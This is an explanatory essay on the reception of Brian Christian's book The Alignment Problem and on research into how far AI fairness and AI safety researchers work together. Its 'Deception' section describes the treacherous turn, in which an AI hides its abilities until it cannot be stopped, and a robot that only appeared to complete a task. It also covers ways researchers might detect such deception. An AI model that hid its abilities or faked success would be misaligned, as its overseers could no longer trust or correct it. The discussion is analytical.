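Christian told Wiblin that he had tried to "sidestep as much of the debate aspect" as possible and to persuade people "by osmosis". He was not very motivated to interview people who thought general AI was a century away, and he assumed people who weren't worried would not read the book. This keeps the story moving, but readers may accept the step from present failures to future catastrophe without seeing the best arguments against it.

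General readers may also miss the step from present harms to long-term risk, since most of them lack the knowledge to make it when the book doesn't spell it out. Shah, who works on AI safety, praised the storytelling but noted that the links between the historical examples and current safety concerns "aren't always explicit", though a knowledgeable reader could make them.

The reviewer Bayesian Investor expected to dislike a book about present-day AI and ended up respecting it, partly because most of it avoids alarmist or emotional language. But the reviewer found it hard to tell how serious Christian thinks the threat is. In one passage, Christian reports that a "growing chorus" of AI researchers believes that, without enough care, "this is literally how the world will end". The reviewer pointed out that Christian does not say whether he agrees.

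Wiblin asked Christian how worried he was compared with the typical AI researcher. Christian never made the comparison or gave a probability. He said it was hard to separate his judgement from his naturally optimistic temperament, and then listed reasons for hope. The field was growing, and some methods had worked that might easily have failed. Even the researchers behind the backflip had not expected it to succeed. His main doubt was whether companies would keep paying for safety research when they could be making products. He later said the evidence suggested we were "up to the task of aligning present-day systems", though he still wanted more people preparing for the chance that he was wrong about what comes next.

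So Christian took the danger seriously and was moderately optimistic, which is more than Bayesian Investor could gather from the book. Some of the ambiguity may come from what he was worried about. Wiblin noted that the closing pages warn of humanity losing control to simplified models of the world in general, more than to AI in particular. Christian gave the example of a car that has no concept of jaywalking and kills jaywalkers until none are left, which makes its model correct. This danger does not require a power-seeking machine, so worrying about it doesn't clearly show how much someone fears superintelligence.

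By 2024 he had become more positive about current methods. He told Hamilton that training on human feedback and Anthropic's use of written principles in training had worked better than he would have imagined a couple of years earlier. But he said nobody knew how well these methods would work on more capable models.

### Deception

The book mentions deception only briefly. Wiblin asked about what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI hides its abilities until nobody can stop it. Christian replied that he was more worried about incompetence than malice, and more about "bullshit" than lies. A liar has to know the truth, have some idea of what you believe, and want you to believe something false, while a bullshitter just says whatever works. He thought AI systems would go through a "long slog" of ordinary misalignment first, like the robot that only appeared to have put an object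 in the right place, and that deception was "waiting for us at the end of that road".

He also hoped that researchers could catch a deceptive machine in ways that are not possible with people. Researchers can examine the machine's internal workings, or ask it a question, return it to its earlier state, ask another, and look for contradictions. He admitted that the tools for looking inside models were about five years behind the most capable systems.

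Another reason for his calm was that he expected progress to be gradual. Wiblin argued that gradual progress should bring warning signs, or failed attempts at deception that researchers could study and guard against, whereas a sudden jump in ability might leave no time for either. But warnings help only if researchers can recognise them, and the best inspection tools Christian knew of worked better on older image-recognition networks than on the large language models that had since become more prominent.

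## How was the book received, and have the two research communities come closer?

Almost all reviewers praised *The Alignment Problem*, and prominent people in both fairness and safety recommended it. But the two research communities still publish mostly separately, and nobody seems to have shown that the book brought them closer.

### The press

In July 2020, three months before the book came out, Publishers Weekly called it "riveting and deeply complex" and recommended it to lay readers. The reviewer highlighted facial recognition that does especially badly on black women and risk scores that courts had adopted without much auditing. The reviewer also liked that Christian refused to be gloomy.

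Kirkus Reviews called the book "technically rich but accessible". Its review began with software that represents each word as a list of numbers, which lets researchers do arithmetic with meanings. When they subtracted "man" from "doctor" and added "woman", they got "nurse". The review then discussed how children learn and how machines might infer human values by watching people.

Neither review mentions extinction or loss of control. Christian had planned the early chapters to lead readers into those subjects, but someone who bought the book because of these reviews would have expected it to be about biased software and how to improve it. Each review is only a few hundred words long, so the omission may just reflect a lack of space.

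David Shaywitz's review in the Wall Street Journal, which the publisher, W. W. Norton, quotes on its page for the book, came closer to Christian's thesis. Shaywitz described the alignment problem as the gap between intention and results. He drew on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's distinction between the purpose people put into a machine and the purpose they really want, which applies to a risk score as well as to a superintelligence.

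Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, reviewed the book for Nature in 2021 and compared it favourably with Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. Christian's website quotes Nature's description of his book as "meticulously researched and superbly written". That June the journalist Ezra Klein called it the best book he had read on AI's "key technical and moral questions", as quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show*. In January 2024, after ChatGPT had made many older books on AI look dated, Stephen Marche still put it first in the New York Times's list of the five best.

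### Endorsements

Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so those on Norton's page show little beyond who was willing to recommend this one. Cathy O'Neil wrote that Christian "masterfully surveys" the AI fairness community, including its philosophical limitations. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI, praised the book's tour of "all the ways that AI goes wrong" and of the attempts to fix it. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, described it as a book about how humanity came to create "a successor for itself".

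O'Neil and Tallinn describe the book very differently, which is a credit to Christian's range, but none of the three endorses the idea that fairness and safety are one project.

There is no known critical review of the book by a fairness researcher. Fairness researchers may have approved of it or simply ignored it. Those who object to an alliance with safety researchers have mostly argued with the safety movement rather than with the book.

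### Readers who knew the subject

Christian told Wiblin that computer scientists had also been keen readers of his earlier books. Shah, a computer scientist who read this one, already knew most of the ideas in it, and often who had thought of them first, but he enjoyed learning how each person had arrived at them. He compared the book to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read.

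A pseudonymous reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a site where people discuss AI safety research, was harder to win over. The reviewer works in machine learning and had grown tired of untestable safety arguments. One such argument depends on the assumption that any superintelligent machine would try to reshape the world, though the reviewer could imagine one that wouldn't. The reviewer expected more of the same from the book and searched it for factual errors, misrepresentations and even debatable opinions.

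The reviewer kept thinking Christian had left something out, then finding it a few pages later. For example, the chapter on shaping describes how B. F. Skinner trained animals with rewards, and the reviewer thought Christian had overlooked that people lead one another by example. Two chapters later, there was a chapter on imitation. Another reader replied that they had made a lot of notes on why Christian should have given the case for COMPAS, and then found that he did.

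The reviewer conceded "through gritted teeth" that the book was fantastic. They considered the chapter on transparency the best machine-learning textbook they had read in a long time, even though it has no equations or code. Their minor complaints were that the chapter on reinforcement did not fully explain animal training and that a book so close to current research might be out of date in a decade or two. LessWrong, a related forum, paid for the review, but the reviewer's initial hostility makes the praise more convincing.

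The reviewer was more combative about bias. Black and white Americans report using marijuana at similar rates, but police arrest black people for it much more often. Suppose police catch seven in every 100 black users and one in every 100 white users. If a program gives everyone arrested the same penalty, black users as a group are punished seven times as heavily for the same behaviour. If it instead equalises the average punishment per user in each group, each white person arrested gets seven times the penalty of a black person arrested. The reviewer wanted police to stop making unequal arrests, which no adjustment to the program can achieve.

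The reviewer also argued that software which associates nurses with women is describing the world accurately, and that replacing biased judges with biased algorithms is progress because people can at least debug an algorithm. The book answers the first argument in a passage quoted in a review by the psychiatrist Declan Grabb (2024), where Christian distinguishes modelling the world as it is from using the model, which changes the world. A hiring filter that has learned to associate nurses with women may turn away men who apply for nursing jobs. The second argument works only if outsiders are allowed to inspect the algorithm, and secrecy was one of O'Neil's main objections to the scores she studied.

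Other readers of the review challenged its account of Google's photo software, which in 2015 labelled black people as gorillas. The reviewer blamed a shortage of black people in the training data. One reader replied that the data had included a good mix of races, and another said that the software had also labelled white people as dogs and seals. They argued that the gorilla label was much worse than the other mistakes because of a long history of racist insult, which a system cannot learn from labelled photographs. If they are right, the software failed partly because it did not represent what people care about, which would make it a better example of Christian's thesis than if it had simply lacked data.

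### Other professions and prizes

Grabb reviewed the book for forensic psychiatrists. He valued it for giving them the background they need to discuss risk scores and other AI tools intelligently. But he thought AI had "evolved beyond simple sentencing algorithms", and wanted his colleagues to ask how more independent systems would respond to suicidal or homicidal patients.

The Lieber Institute's review, *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem*, written partly for military lawyers, applies the book to autonomous weapons. Christian only briefly mentions "killer robots" in the last chapter, so the reviewer had to make most of that connection.

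The book was a finalist for the Los Angeles Times prize for science and technology books. In 2022 it won a science communication award from the US National Academies, which Hamilton says honours work that informs the general public about science, engineering or medicine. The Chinese translation also won a prize, according to CHAI's *"The Alignment Problem" Wins Xingdu Book Award* (2024). These prizes are good evidence that Christian explained the research well, but the judges were not assessing whether fairness and safety belong together.

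### Do the two communities work together?

No study has turned up that measures the book's effect on researchers. The nearest thing to evidence is a citation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, list the book among research that examines where AI ethics and AI safety meet. They also mention the new International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings both groups to one conference. ("AI ethics" in these studies is broader than fairness research, but includes it.)

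*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides better evidence of how far apart the communities are. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to find the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. About 45 per cent matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent only ethics keywords, and 9.5 per cent both. They then mapped which researchers had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

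They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields lowers both groups' percentages but counts only once in the total. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If researchers had paired up without regard to field, about 49 would have been between the two.

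That gap is wide, but the two fields are not cleanly divided. Of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, 51 per cent had matched keywords from both fields, which means they already use some of the vocabulary of each. The percentages above fit a network with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller apparently left these people out or assigned each of them to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two sides. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, so this is weak evidence about the divide itself. Better evidence is that only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher could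 be linked in five steps or fewer, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on safety, many of them from research labs' own websites. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. It classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. The other 163 papers divide as follows:

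| | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the other field's framing | 26 | 6 |
| Place the two side by side without much engagement | 24 | 48 |
| Engage with the other field and connect the two | 21 | 38 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their 95.4 per cent also includes any paper that had no reason to bring them up, such as one on making image recognition robust to noise. The figures for the small categories are also uncertain. When the researchers first scored a sample themselves, their scores often differed from the model's, and agreement became substantial only after they had read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores.

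They found that about 25 per cent of the papers connecting the two fields deal with reward models and similar methods, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. These connecting papers typically apply a safety technique to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow, and Christian's later research on reward models does much the same. But none of the 59 connecting papers deals with resistance to attacks or other robustness problems, which a fifth of the disengaged papers address. Papers in the three smaller categories tend to mention discrimination as a danger more often than disengaged papers do, but to contribute fewer methods for reducing it. The shared work is mostly about values and governance, whereas Christian's hunch was that the problems were related even at a technical level.

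One reason for this may be that technical researchers value research with human participants less than their colleagues do and collaborate less across disciplines. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) reports these differences after surveying 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewing 17, though almost everyone thought such research was valuable. Most of those surveyed were recruited through the joint safety and ethics conference, so the gap may well be wider among people who would never attend it.

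This evidence does not show whether the two communities have moved closer since 2020. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in the year the book appeared, and their main results combine all the years. Co-authorship is also a strict measure of closeness, since researchers can learn from each other's work without writing a paper together. Christian's claim that his view had "aged well" was about what people believe, which these studies do not measure.

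### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some of the hostility between the communities comes from a fear that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk has this effect on the public. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits.

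According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants remained much more concerned about present problems than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

Even this result caused friction. When Emma Hoes announced it, she contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the finding but called her wording "beyond obnoxious".

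The experiments are good evidence about individual readers, who can worry more about two things at once. Funding is different, because a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two laboratories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also considered the distraction argument in politics. The argument requires that talk of existential risk shifts political attention towards the future, and that this shift takes attention away from present harms. They found both claims largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown. This counts against the simple form of the argument, though attention to present harms might have grown faster without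 talk of existential risk.

Some evidence also supports Christian's decision to start with familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work mostly for advocacy groups, report that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### The case against an alliance

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to much more than distraction. Gebru, a computer scientist, showed with Joy Buolamwini in 2018 that commercial face-analysis software did worst on darker-skinned women. Her research is therefore part of the story in the first part of the book. Torres, a philosopher, once supported longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.

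*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) argues that the drive to build AI as capable as people grew out of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. It traces these movements' ideals to twentieth-century eugenics. On this account, the people warning about superintelligence and the people trying to build it share a worldview, and the language of safety helps companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already doing. A fairness researcher who accepts this has good reason not to join forces with safety researchers, because doing so would lend the project credibility. Bo and colleagues describe a related complaint, that safety research's ties to these movements have made it ideologically uniform and shut out outsiders.

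One reply is that a problem can be real whatever the beliefs of the people who first worried about it. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot would still knock over the vase if longtermism did not exist. This answers the argument from origins but not the point about power, since the movements' beliefs can still affect which problems get funded and who is hired to work on them.

Another reply is to define safety more broadly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and others, which would make much fairness research part of safety. Critics could reasonably see this as a takeover of fairness research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one community can use the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities.

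Some fairness researchers also object that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2022 paper that makes this argument. The argument was a useful corrective to companies' marketing, but it gets weaker as AI systems improve.

Some people on the engineering side also doubt an alliance. Roytburg and Miller describe their complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. That complaint doesn't fit much fairness research, since Chouldechova's equation is as exact as anything in *Concrete Problems*. It applies better to broad demands for institutional change, but those were never meant as instructions to engineers.

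Christian's thesis does least to answer the objection about power. Someone can agree that arrest records and the circling bicycle involve the same kind of error and still refuse to work with the companies building the most powerful systems. Christian partly recognised this when he told Hamilton that the question of whose values a system follows is "fundamentally political".

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, one of whom is affiliated with Google DeepMind, recommend that researchers work on particular problems both fields share, such as what a safety test can prove. They do not call for the communities to form an alliance, merge or adopt the same philosophy. They accept that open confrontation is sometimes more useful, because it can expose whose evidence counts and how money shapes the debate.
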